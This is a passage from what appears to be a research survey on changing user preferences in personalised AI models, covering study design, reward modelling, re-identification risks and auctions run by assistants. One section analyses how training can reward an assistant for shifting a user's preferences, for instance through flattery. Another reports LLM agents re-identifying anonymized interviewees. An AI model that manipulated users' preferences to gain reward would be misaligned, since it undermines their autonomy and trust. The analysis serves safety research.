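The record of Nadia's preferences must come from outside the transcript, because labels based on the transcript would only be further guesses. A separate app could show her two replies every fortnight and ask which she would rather receive. The app should specify the situation, such as reading on her phone between meetings or doing coursework at her desk, because her preference may depend on it. The assistant must never see her answers.

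### Separating noise from change

Some of her answers will differ from one survey to the next by chance. To find out how many, researchers can repeat a question within a few days, when few preferences will have changed, and again weeks later. Let r be the share of two-way answers that match after a few days and r_t the share that match after t weeks. If a share c of the preferences has really reversed, then:

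r_t = r(1 − c) + (1 − r)c

Solving for c gives:

c = (r − r_t) / (2r − 1)

In the earlier example of 1,000 preferences, 85% of answers matched when nothing had changed, and 78% matched after a month. Although 22% of the answers differed after a month, the formula gives 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%, which is the share of preferences that had reversed. The formula estimates how many preferences changed but doesn't identify which ones.

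The margin of error around that 10% would be about seven points with 400 repeated questions at each interval, and about two points with 4,000. Two hundred people could supply 4,000 by repeating 20 questions each, although answers from the same person are not fully independent. The gap between the first two answers also has to be long enough for people to forget their first answer. If they repeat it from memory, r will be too high, and so will the estimate of change.

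### Life events and people without them

Li and colleagues' 13-week study is a good model for recording events. Participants reported other significant events besides the ones they had planned. The preferences linked to an old event stayed in later surveys, so researchers can check whether a change lasted. When a rating differed from a participant's own forecast by two points or more, the participant could explain why.

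HorizonBench was calibrated without a comparison group of people who had no such event. Researchers can't assign promotions at random, but they can compare people whose planned event happened with people whose event fell through. Both groups wanted the event, so they should be more alike than people who planned something and people who planned nothing. They will still differ somewhat, because an illness that cancels a holiday can also change what someone wants. An oversubscribed course that picks its students by lottery provides comparable groups, because chance decides who gets in.

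Surveys two weeks apart can show when a preference changed only to within two weeks. More frequent surveys would narrow that window, but they would take more of people's time and may influence their answers.

### Different assistants at random

Users of a terse assistant who like short answers may have come to like them by using it, or they may have chosen it because they already liked them. Random assignment can distinguish these explanations, so the study should include the trial proposed earlier, in which some people get short answers and others get answers that include every step.

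Some people will get an assistant that suits them less well, so researchers have to disclose this in the consent form and let participants override the default. Researchers should still count those who override it with the assistant they were assigned, because leaving them out would bias the comparison, as uneven dropout could in *Talk2AI*. Switching everyone to the other assistant halfway through would save money, but any effect of the first assistant could carry over into the second half.

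### How many people this takes

Suppose 17.5% of events are followed by a change, as in the 13-week study, and assume that the rate without an event is 10%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of observations needed in each group is then:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

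Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.175 and 0.10, n is about 330.

That formula assumes independent observations, but one person usually supplies several, and some people's ratings move more than others'. If the 470 events in Li and colleagues' study had been independent, the 95% interval around 17.5% would have run from about 14.1% to 20.9%. They got 13.2% to 21.9% by resampling whole participants. This suggests that the 470 events carried about as much information as 290 independent ones, so a new study would need about 1.6 times as many observations as the formula gives.

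The last two columns below assume that each person supplies three events that happened and three that fell through, and that a third of the recruits leave:

| Rate without an event | Independent observations per group | Allowing for repeated observations | People who finish | People to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 160 | 55 | 80 |
| 10% | 330 | 530 | 175 | 265 |
| 13% | 1,000 | 1,600 | 535 | 800 |

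The required study size could vary tenfold depending on the rate without an event, which is unknown, so a pilot should measure that rate first. The 13-week data could give a first estimate. They include at most 483 other events with linked ratings, some of them incomplete. If the true rates were 17.5% and 10%, a comparison of the two sets would have at best about a 75% chance of detecting the difference.

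Randomly assigning each person one assistant requires more people, because each person counts only once, however many surveys they answer. Detecting the same difference between two assistants would take about 330 people per assistant. If a third of participants drop out, researchers would have to recruit about 1,000 in total.

### Choices with real consequences

A user has nothing at stake when she says she prefers short explanations, so she may give the answer that sounds sensible even if it isn't true. A measurement is incentive-compatible if people do best for themselves by answering truthfully. The best-known incentive-compatible method for measuring how much people would pay for something is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

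Suppose the researchers give Nadia £10 and offer her a pocket guide to statistics, which is worth £4 to her:

1. She states the most she would pay for the guide.
2. The researchers draw a price at random between £0 and £10.
3. If the price is no higher than the amount she stated, she buys the guide at the drawn price. If it is higher, she keeps her money and gets no guide.

The amount she states decides whether she buys, but never what she pays. If she states £6 and the price is £5, she pays £5 for something worth £4 to her. If she states £2 and the price is £3, she misses a guide that she would have been glad to buy. When every price is equally likely, stating an amount b for something worth v gives her an average gain of (vb − b²/2) / 10:

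| Amount she states | Chance that she buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 20% | £0.60 |
| £3 | 30% | £0.75 |
| £4 | 40% | £0.80 |
| £5 | 50% | £0.75 |
| £6 | 60% | £0.60 |

She does best by stating £4. If she later gives a price for a long textbook with every step worked out, the researchers can compare both amounts with her assistant's predictions. They should keep these choices from the assistant and use them only for testing.

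She has little incentive to avoid small errors, since being £1 out costs her only 5p on average. A more serious objection is that people misunderstand the procedure. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, used a simple experiment to measure a preference they already knew, and it gave the wrong answer because some participants had misread the rules. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) reported broadly the same results. The suspected mistake is that people think they will pay the amount they state.

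If Nadia makes that mistake, stating £2 will seem like her best plan, because she thinks a lower figure will get her a bargain. The researchers would then record half her true value, and if she has understood the rules by the next survey and states £4, they would see her valuation double although her preference had not changed. The price range can distort answers too. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the top of the range influenced sellers' asking prices, so researchers who changed the range halfway through a study could mistake the effect for a change in preference.

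Practice rounds can reveal some misunderstandings of the rules. For example, researchers can offer Nadia a voucher that she can exchange for £3 in cash. If she understands the rules, she should state a price of £3. Researchers could also drop prices, ask her to choose between pairs of items, such as the guide and the textbook, and give her the item she chose in one randomly selected pair. This is easier to understand, but it shows only which item she prefers, not by how much.

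When participants choose between kinds of reply from the assistant, the consequence can be that they get the kind they chose. Nadia could choose the default length of her work answers for the coming week and then get it. This costs nothing, whereas giving £10 to each of 200 people costs up to £2,000 a round. Paying one randomly chosen participant in ten would cut that to £200, but would reduce the average cost of a £1 error from 5p to half a penny.

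### When surveys change the answers

A survey that asks Nadia about answer length every two weeks may make her think about it for the first time. She might then tell her assistant that she likes short answers, and the survey would have turned an implicit preference into an explicit one.

Surveys can change what people do, even months later. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) randomly chose which people to survey in five field studies, then measured later behaviour without relying on self-reports. In the three health studies, surveyed people were more likely to treat their water or take out medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, the survey had no detectable effect on borrowing. According to the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, surveyed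 households in one of the insurance studies were 25% more likely to enrol, although at most six of several hundred questions were about insurance. Most likely, the survey drew attention to something people had neglected.

The average effect seems to be much smaller. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The six preregistered trials showed no effect (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), and there were signs that trials without an effect had often gone unpublished. All these trials measured health behaviour, so they are only a rough guide to how surveys affect preferences for an assistant's replies.

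Choosing may change preferences as well. In the classic test, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rises. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that this test is seriously flawed because the first ratings are noisy. The choice may reveal which item the person liked more all along, in which case the second rating would rise without any change in preference. A preference dataset that uses both ratings and choices would face the same problem unless some people rate the items twice before choosing.

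Researchers can test for survey effects by varying how often they ask. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, prompted 313 students either three or nine times a day for a week. Both groups became surer of what they were feeling over the week, by about the same amount. No group answered only at the start and end, so we can't tell whether the questions or something else caused the change. Both groups also rated how sure they were three times a day, so only the number of other questions differed.

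A preference study should randomly assign people to at least three groups, surveyed every two weeks, every two months, or only at the start and end. At the end, every group should be offered the same choices, with real consequences. These choices are needed because repeated questions can change either people's behaviour or only how they report it, as *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) explains. If the groups differ in their ratings but not in their choices, the surveys have probably changed only the reporting.

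With 200 people in each group, this test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting one as small as 0.06 would take about 4,400 people per group. A realistic study could rule out a large survey effect but not the small one Miles and colleagues found.

### Who leaves and who volunteers

Most experiments that varied the number of daily questionnaires found no difference in how many people answered, according to *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*. In Ottenstein and colleagues' study, both groups answered about two thirds of their prompts. But only 318 of the 474 people who completed the first survey took part in the following week, partly because the app had technical problems. *Talk2AI* kept only 29% of the people who registered. These studies lasted four weeks at most, so losses over six months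 could be worse.

Which users leave a study can bias its results more than how many leave. Suppose 20% of users change a preference, and half of those leave because a new job or baby takes up their time, while only a fifth of the other users leave. Among those who stay, 13.5% will have changed a preference, so the dataset would understate change by about a third. The 13-week data can't show whether this happened, because they include only the 160 people who completed every survey. A new study should keep the early records of people who leave and pay them to answer one last short survey.

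Volunteers are also unusual from the start. Participants in the 13-week study were young and mostly worked in AI-related jobs; 80% were single, 99% had a university degree and 3% lived in rural areas. Researchers often correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but this fails when a group is almost absent. At most one of the 160 participants was 40 or older, and that person would have to represent everyone that age. Recruiting set numbers of people by age, job and region would help, but it costs more than taking whoever applies. Even then, people who refuse to share months of private conversation may want different things from an assistant than people who agree.

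### Consent and re-identification

Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of interviews about how people use AI. The script for its general workforce interviews had promised that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", as *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) points out. Researchers have since linked some of the transcripts to likely authors:

| Transcripts examined | Linked to a person |
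|---|---|
| Scientists who mentioned specific projects | 6 of 24 |
| Scientists, in a second study | 9 of 33 |
| All transcripts | 43 of 1,250 |

The second row comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and the third from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). The rates are uncertain because the researchers checked the matches by hand without knowing the true identities. Most of the 1,250 people remained unidentified. Scientists are easier to identify because their published work matches their descriptions.

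A months-long chat history would probably be riskier. Wen and Li also made 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles. Just under half of the identifying details in these interviews appeared in the first of eight answers, and the rest came later. A user like Nadia might send hundreds of messages, and any of them could add another detail.

Removing names is not enough to keep people anonymous. When Wen and Li masked names and similar details in interviews that models could already identify, at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Replacing personal details with false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but it would also ruin a preference dataset. Nadia's promotion, hospital and course help identify her, but the promotion is also the evidence that her preference changed.

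The transcripts should therefore stay on a secure server where approved researchers can run their tests, and only the ratings should be public. This makes it harder for outsiders to check results. It also complicates testing commercial models, because sending them the histories would mean sharing Nadia's messages with another company. Li and colleagues made a similar trade-off in the 13-week data by releasing age, job and other characteristics only as totals. That protects participants, but nobody else can check whether preferences change more often in one group than in another.

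Participants should give separate permission for recording, for use by other researchers and for testing outside models. They should also be able to remove a conversation before anyone reads it. They will probably remove the most personal ones, where a change in preferences may be easiest to see, so researchers should at least record how many were removed. If a participant shares a work rota, their consent doesn't cover the colleagues named in it, and those colleagues' details would have to be removed even if that loses some context.

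### A cheaper hybrid

Most teams can't follow 1,000 people for half a year. They could instead measure how preferences change in a smaller group, build simulated users whose preferences change in the same way, and check the results on a few dozen real people. HorizonBench takes the first two steps, and people checked a small sample of its answers.

This produces thousands of test questions with known answers without exposing private conversations. But the simulated users can't be more accurate than the human data they are based on. If part of the 17.5% is noise, the simulated users change too often.

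A simulator could also match the overall rate of change but link events to the wrong preferences, so that promotions changed people's taste in food and illnesses changed their working style. In HorizonBench, a language model decides what each event changes. The human ratings covered everyday matters such as food, planning and risk, while many of the test questions are about how an assistant should word its support.

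A small human sample can catch large errors but may miss small ones. If 100 people each supply one test question, a model's accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the check would miss a simulator that is five points too easy. An automatic judge can't easily replace those people. The judge that Wang and colleagues built reached a correlation of only 0.42 with real ratings in a test on 20 users, even with a stronger model.

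No hybrid dataset can show whether an assistant changes what people want. A simulated Nadia will come to like short answers after a month of them only if someone wrote that rule or the model simulating her happens to behave that way.

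## Training models on changing preferences

Most training on human preferences starts from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same message and picks one. A reward model turns many such choices into a score for any reply. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(x, r) is the reward of reply r in context x, then:

P(r₁ preferred to r₂) = σ(R(x, r₁) − R(x, r₂))

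The sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), turns a difference in reward into a probability. Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2.2 gives the reply with the higher reward a 90% chance. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that receive high rewards. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

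The formula leaves out the user. Adding her state gives:

P(r₁ preferred to r₂) = σ(R(x, r₁; u_t) − R(x, r₂; u_t))

Here t is the time of the choice. If Nadia picked a two-page answer in January and a three-line one in July, this version can fit both choices. Without u_t, the two choices contradict each other, and the best fit gives both replies the same reward. In practice, developers have to replace u_t with a substitute, such as the date, her past choices or a written profile.

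### Pooling old and new choices

Suppose a user has compared the same two styles of reply, A and B, 100 times. She chose A in 54 of the first 60 comparisons (90%) and in 4 of the last 40 (10%), so she now clearly prefers B. But A won 58% of all the comparisons, so a reward model trained on the pooled data scores A higher. It would learn the same preference from a user who had always mildly preferred A.

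| Treatment of the 100 comparisons | Estimated chance that she picks A now |
|---|---|
| Pool them all | 58% |
| Discard all but the last 60 | 37% |
| Discard all but the last 40 | 10% |
| Reduce the weight by 1% for each step back in time | 48% |
| Reduce the weight by 5% for each step back in time | 20% |
| Model one change, with separate rates before and after | 10% |

Discarding old comparisons works well only if the cut-off is close to the date of the change. Down-weighting them doesn't require knowing that date, but it wastes data when preferences haven't changed. If each comparison is weighted 5% less than the next more recent one, 100 comparisons carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

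Modelling the change keeps all the data and can treat each preference separately. Nadia's promotion affected how long an answer she wants, but probably not whether she likes jargon, and weighting her choices only by how old they are would discount the evidence about both. But the model needs an assumption about how often preferences change. It also needs enough new choices to tell a change from noise, and more of them when the preference is weak.

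In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) modified DPO to give older comparisons less weight. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on comparisons spread over 100 time steps and tested it on the newest preferences. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a change point and a different one labelled the rest. When the change came late and affected most of the labels, down-weighting beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 points. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well.

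In another experiment, opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Down-weighting old comparisons scored above 60%, and ordinary DPO scored about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference, so including a date may not be enough to make a model use it. In a smaller test on artificial data, discarding old comparisons worked about as well as down-weighting them but took more training.

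All these changes came from swapping reward models or countries, so the experiments don't show how well down-weighting works when people change their minds. For one dataset, the researchers also calculated the rate of down-weighting from the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know.

Better weighting can't make up for a lack of new evidence. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that learns which aspects of reviews to include in each user's summary. When a simulated user's interest shifted from one aspect to another, the system's estimates lagged because feedback arrived only after each summary. A version that selected material partly at random recovered better than one that did not. Similarly, an assistant that always sends Nadia three lines gets no evidence of whether she would now choose two pages.

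### Pooling different users

Pooling preferences across users causes the same problem. If one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, a shared reward model scores both styles about equally and suits neither user (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, which can include the person's identity and the date. If both are missing, the model treats Nadia's choices in January and July as if they came from two anonymous people.

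They proved that standard preference learning then ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that measures a reply's average chance of beating another reply. Suppose 60% of users prefer three lines, then one page, then two pages, and the other 40% prefer one page, then two pages, then three lines.

| Reply | Beats three lines | Beats one page | Beats two pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
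| Three lines | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One page | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Two pages | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the one-page reply first, although 60% of users prefer the three-line reply to either alternative. If nobody had compared the two-page reply with the others, the three-line reply would have ranked first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

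A Borda count can also give too little weight to people who care strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of them from richer families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information costs 80% of users 1 point each and is worth 20 points to each of the rest. Including it would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but the reward model learns to score answers higher without it. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

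The Borda result assumes unlimited data and pairs of replies chosen uniformly at random. Real training data meets neither condition, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than the exact ranking a developer will get.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of rewards for each reply instead of a single number. They used data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can use a drop like this to detect that some hidden context matters, but not to learn what a particular user wants.

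### Reward models that know the user

The simplest way to give a reward model information about a user is to put her past comparisons in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

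The comparisons did affect the models' predictions. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from about 49% to at least 97%. But the researchers suggest that the models relied on other clues, such as the user's earlier questions. A reward model like this could have Nadia's July choices in its prompt and still miss that she had changed her mind.

Their solution uses each comparison to update a small set of weights kept for that user. The update strengthens the link between the chosen reply and a high reward, and weakens it for the rejected reply. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best earlier methods. But old and recent comparisons have the same influence, so the user with 60 old choices of style A and 40 recent choices of another style would probably still get style A.

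Benchmark scores can overstate how well reward models know a user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each with two replies written by Gemini 3 Flash, one that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash also scored highest at telling the replies apart, with 75.94% on its best of three subject areas. The models did not see the user's history in this test, so they must have relied on something other than knowledge of the user. People rated the replies that met the criteria 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6, so the models could probably identify some of the right replies by their general quality.

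Adding users' raw histories lowered accuracy. Models fine-tuned for the task scored between 49% and 68%, but this is weak evidence against personalised reward models because the benchmark has only one question per user, and some of the methods normally learn from several.

*P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that first writes a description of what the user seems to want in the current context, then turns it into weighted criteria and scores replies against them. Nadia could read the description and correct it if it were wrong, which she can't do with a model's weights.

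### Learning from what users say

Users rarely compare two replies, but they often say what is wrong with the one they got. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% repeated or refined a request with some feedback, while only 1.3% expressed satisfaction. The researchers also summarised users' preferences from their chat histories. For a random 5,000 users, they reported:

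| | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert level, 59.8% | Easy for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Amount of detail | Expansive, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious, 84.5% | Casual, 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |

On each dimension, at least 84% of users seemed to have a clear preference. Users were most evenly divided on how much detail they wanted, so a shared reward model would disappoint many of them. But these preference labels are inferences from the chats, and no user confirmed them. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for business letters would appear to prefer a serious tone in general. A single label also hides change, although the researchers noticed that some users' needs varied by subject or over time.

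Jin and colleagues used the conversations to train Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites a reply in response to the user's follow-up, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. In the second, which also works without a follow-up, the model writes 64 replies, and a reward model given a profile of the user picks the best and the worst.

OpenAI's o3 judged the trained models' replies against ChatGPT's original replies to 100 users. When the models had each user's profile, the rewriting method raised the share of comparisons won on personalisation from 39.8% to 62.5%. Training with a reward model that ignored the profiles raised it to 54.2%. In a separate study, ten people judged 50 replies each and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. In both tests, the judges assessed replies to someone else's messages.

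The feedback needed a lot of filtering. In tests on real users' conversations, the rewriting method gained 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. The filter removed rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, so it could discard rewrites that the user would have preferred. The researchers also count feedback "misaligned with common expectations" as noise, so filtering could remove unusual but genuine preferences. The training data was also mismatched, because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' reactions to the old ones.

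*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on user complaints and, despite its name, does not track preference drift. In WildFeedback, a dataset based on WildChat, GPT-4 labelled about 12% of conversations as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. DRIFT uses the reply that the user disliked as the rejected one. The model being trained writes the preferred reply, with the complaint and an instruction to improve in its prompt, but the method does not check that this reply is better.

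After training with DRIFT, Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but correcting for the length of replies reduced that gain from about 9 points to 3. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer replies, which would not suit a user who wants short ones. No users judged the results. DRIFT also pools everyone's complaints, so it can't learn that one person wants more detail and another wants less.

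### Training on simulated people first

A new user has no history of complaints or comparisons for an assistant to learn from. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training an assistant on simulated people before adapting it to real ones. The assistant makes suggestions unprompted, so it has to learn when to interrupt as well as what to say.

GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each of 1,000 personas, and the simulated users reacted to the assistant's suggestions. This produced about 100,000 examples, each labelled with the preferences involved, such as timing, tone or how much the assistant may do without asking. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on these examples. Once in use, the assistant adapts to its user without changing its main weights. If the user rejects a suggestion and explains why, the system shifts the model's internal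 activity away from that suggestion and towards what she asked for. Repeated feedback strengthens the shift, and without further feedback it fades. This fading is another form of down-weighting, but as a preference fades, the assistant returns to average behaviour, which may not suit the user either.

The researchers then showed 34 people pairs of replies to everyday situations, one from the personalised assistant and one from an unpersonalised one. Each person judged ten pairs, and overall they chose the personalised reply 62% of the time. The 95% interval is about 57% to 67%, or wider if each person's choices are correlated.

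More importantly, the replies were personalised for simulated personas whom the participants knew nothing about. Participants chose the reply that felt more appropriate to the situation, so the 62% shows that they tended to like these replies, not that the assistant had learned their own preferences. Xuan and colleagues call the result descriptive.

A second test with the same people is closer to real personalisation. Each person used one of three assistants, assigned at random: one that adapted to their feedback, one that never adapted, and one that adapted only every other time. People with the adaptive assistant rated trust, comfort and satisfaction higher on average than those with the fixed one. With only about 11 people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

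The simulated results depended heavily on which model played the user. The same assistant scored 0.92 out of 1 for interaction quality with GPT-4.1 as the user, 0.95 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4. Increasing the number of training personas from 100 to 1,000 did not improve results overall, perhaps because the added personas expressed much the same preferences.

### When training rewards changing the user

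Giving Nadia's recent choices more weight makes sense if her promotion changed what she wants. But conversations with AI sometimes change what people want too, and if the assistant caused the change, the same method rewards it for changing her preferences.

Suppose Nadia initially rates a detailed answer 6 and a short one 4. After three short answers, she gets used to them and starts to rate short answers 9 and detailed ones 3. If she receives only detailed answers, her ratings stay as they were. The best policy over ten replies depends on which ratings count:

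| Ratings that count | Ten detailed answers | Ten short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Her original ratings | 60 | 40 |
| Her rating of each reply when she receives it | 60 | 75 |
| Her ratings at the end | 60 | 90 |

If training rewards her satisfaction at the time or at the end, the assistant gets more reward by changing her preference. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training from human feedback resembles the last row, because people judge replies after reading them. By then, a reply may already have influenced their judgment, for instance through flattery.

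A system that looked less far ahead would not have the incentive in this example, since short answers pull ahead only after the fifth reply. But looking less far ahead can create other incentives. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets more attention now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click would choose clickbait.

They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each. Considering only the next reply is one of them, and the others are:

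| Preferences that count | Reason to use them | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | The assistant gets no credit for changing them | The user can't change her mind |
| Those at the time of each reply | She judges each reply as she experiences it | Early influence can pay off later |
| Those at the end | People may judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections don't count |
| Those she would have developed without the assistant | She can still change naturally | The assistant gets no credit for helping her improve on them |
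| Those at the time, provided the assistant has no influence on them | This rules out manipulation | The assistant may be unable to do anything useful |
| Reflective preferences, or another set treated as correct | Impulses and biases count for less | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
| Every set she could come to hold | No version of her ends up worse off than without the assistant | Doing nothing may be the only option |

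Using only the original preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Reflective preferences are hard to identify even when a user states her wishes clearly. In Carroll's example, a user named Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The first request sounds more considered, but she may have thought carefully before changing her mind.

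A user's behaviour can be misleading evidence of their preferences. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open a recommendation, but whose impulses determine how long they stay. In that model, time spent is poor evidence of what they value. Nadia's deliberate choice of a default answer length should therefore be better evidence of her preferences than the length of her chats. But if she chooses after a month of short answers, the assistant may have influenced her choice.

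The last objective in the table avoids choosing between versions of the user, but it may not give a useful answer. For Bob, who would come to like conspiracy theories if the system showed them to him, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. For Nadia, if having no assistant is worth 0, ten detailed answers score 60 by her original ratings and 30 by her changed ones, while ten short answers score 40 and 90 respectively. Both policies beat having no assistant, so the objective allows both. Neither is better by both sets of ratings, so the developer still has to choose between them.

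## Using inferred preferences in auctions, matching and group decisions

When an assistant misjudges how long an answer Nadia wants, the mistake affects only her. But if it misjudges her preferences when bidding for her in an auction or ranking job placements for her, it can also change what other people get and what they pay.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for such decisions. The designer relies on what participants report, and people may lie if it helps them, so designers look for strategy-proof rules. Under a strategy-proof rule, no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

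In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, Nadia's own bid never sets the price she pays, so she does best by bidding what the item is worth to her. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea beyond single items. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the value that the others lose because she took part.

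These guarantees assume that people know their own values and submit them. If an assistant instead infers those values from months of conversation, the report it submits can be wrong even if nobody lied. Nadia may also gain by misleading the assistant, depending on how it uses what she says.

### How errors spread

Suppose Nadia and a colleague both want a second-hand textbook, which is worth £10 to her and £8 to him. With accurate bids, she wins and pays £8. But her assistant relies on an old remark about saving money and bids £7, so the colleague wins. The book goes to someone who values it £2 less. Other errors have different effects:

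| Bid for Nadia | Bid for her colleague | Winner | Price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 (correct) | £8 (correct) | Nadia | £8 | £0 |
| £7 | £8 | Colleague | £7 | £2 |
| £14 | £8 | Nadia | £8 | £0 |
| £7 | £5 | Nadia | £5 | £0 |
| £10 | £12 | Colleague | £10 | £2 |

In the third row, a £4 error does no harm. In the fourth, both bids are £3 too low, so the right person still wins, but the seller gets less. In the last row, the colleague pays £10 for a book he values at £8, so he would have been better off without an assistant.

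The same reasoning gives a limit for larger problems. Suppose the assistants misjudge each of n people's values for every possible allocation by at most e. Let A be the allocation with the highest true total value, W, and let B be the one with the highest inferred total value, Ŵ. The mechanism picks B. Then:

W(B) ≥ Ŵ(B) − ne ≥ Ŵ(A) − ne ≥ W(A) − 2ne

The first and last steps hold because the true and inferred totals for any allocation differ by at most ne. The middle step holds because B has the highest inferred total. Choosing B instead of A therefore loses at most 2ne.

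With 100 people and errors of up to £3, the loss could in theory reach £600, but only if every assistant undervalued A by £3 and overvalued B by £3. Independent errors largely cancel, so the error in a total of 100 values is typically closer to £30 than to £300. They cancel less if all the assistants use the same model and it makes similar errors for everyone. In an auction of a single item, the loss is at most 2e however many people bid, because it depends only on the values of the actual winner and the bidder who should have won.

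A similar argument limits what one person could gain from a different report under VCG. Her net benefit is her true value for the outcome plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that her report can't affect. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the same sum, but with her inferred value in place of her true one. The two sums differ by at most e for any outcome, so the chosen outcome is within 2e of the best she could have obtained. Nadia could have gained £2 from a correct bid, which is within the limit of £6 for an error of £3. This limit holds even if other assistants misjudge their users badly, because the argument treats their reports as fixed.

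A designer has to know e to use either limit, but the usual accuracy scores don't measure it. A model that predicts 75% of someone's choices may be wrong about the rest by a little or by hundreds of pounds.

An assistant that can estimate its margin of error can avoid some of the damage by asking the user. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of language models as bidders, also uses an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises step by step and bidders drop out. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. If Nadia's assistant can only estimate that the book is worth between £4 and £10 to her, it can stay in until £4 without consulting her, and needs to ask her only if a rival is still bidding at that price.

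### Whether to tell your own assistant the truth

In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) works out how much a user could gain by misdescribing herself to her own assistant. The gain is the most the assistant would achieve for her after any other description, minus what it achieves after an honest one. Honesty is therefore best only if it already leads the assistant to the best action that any description could produce.

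An assistant that bids whatever value Nadia states meets this condition in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. Suppose the book is worth £10 to her and her rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10. If she tells the assistant £10, she wins but gains nothing. If she says £5, she wins half the time and gains £5 each time she wins, an average of £2.50. If the assistant lowered the bid for her, she would have no reason to understate her value.

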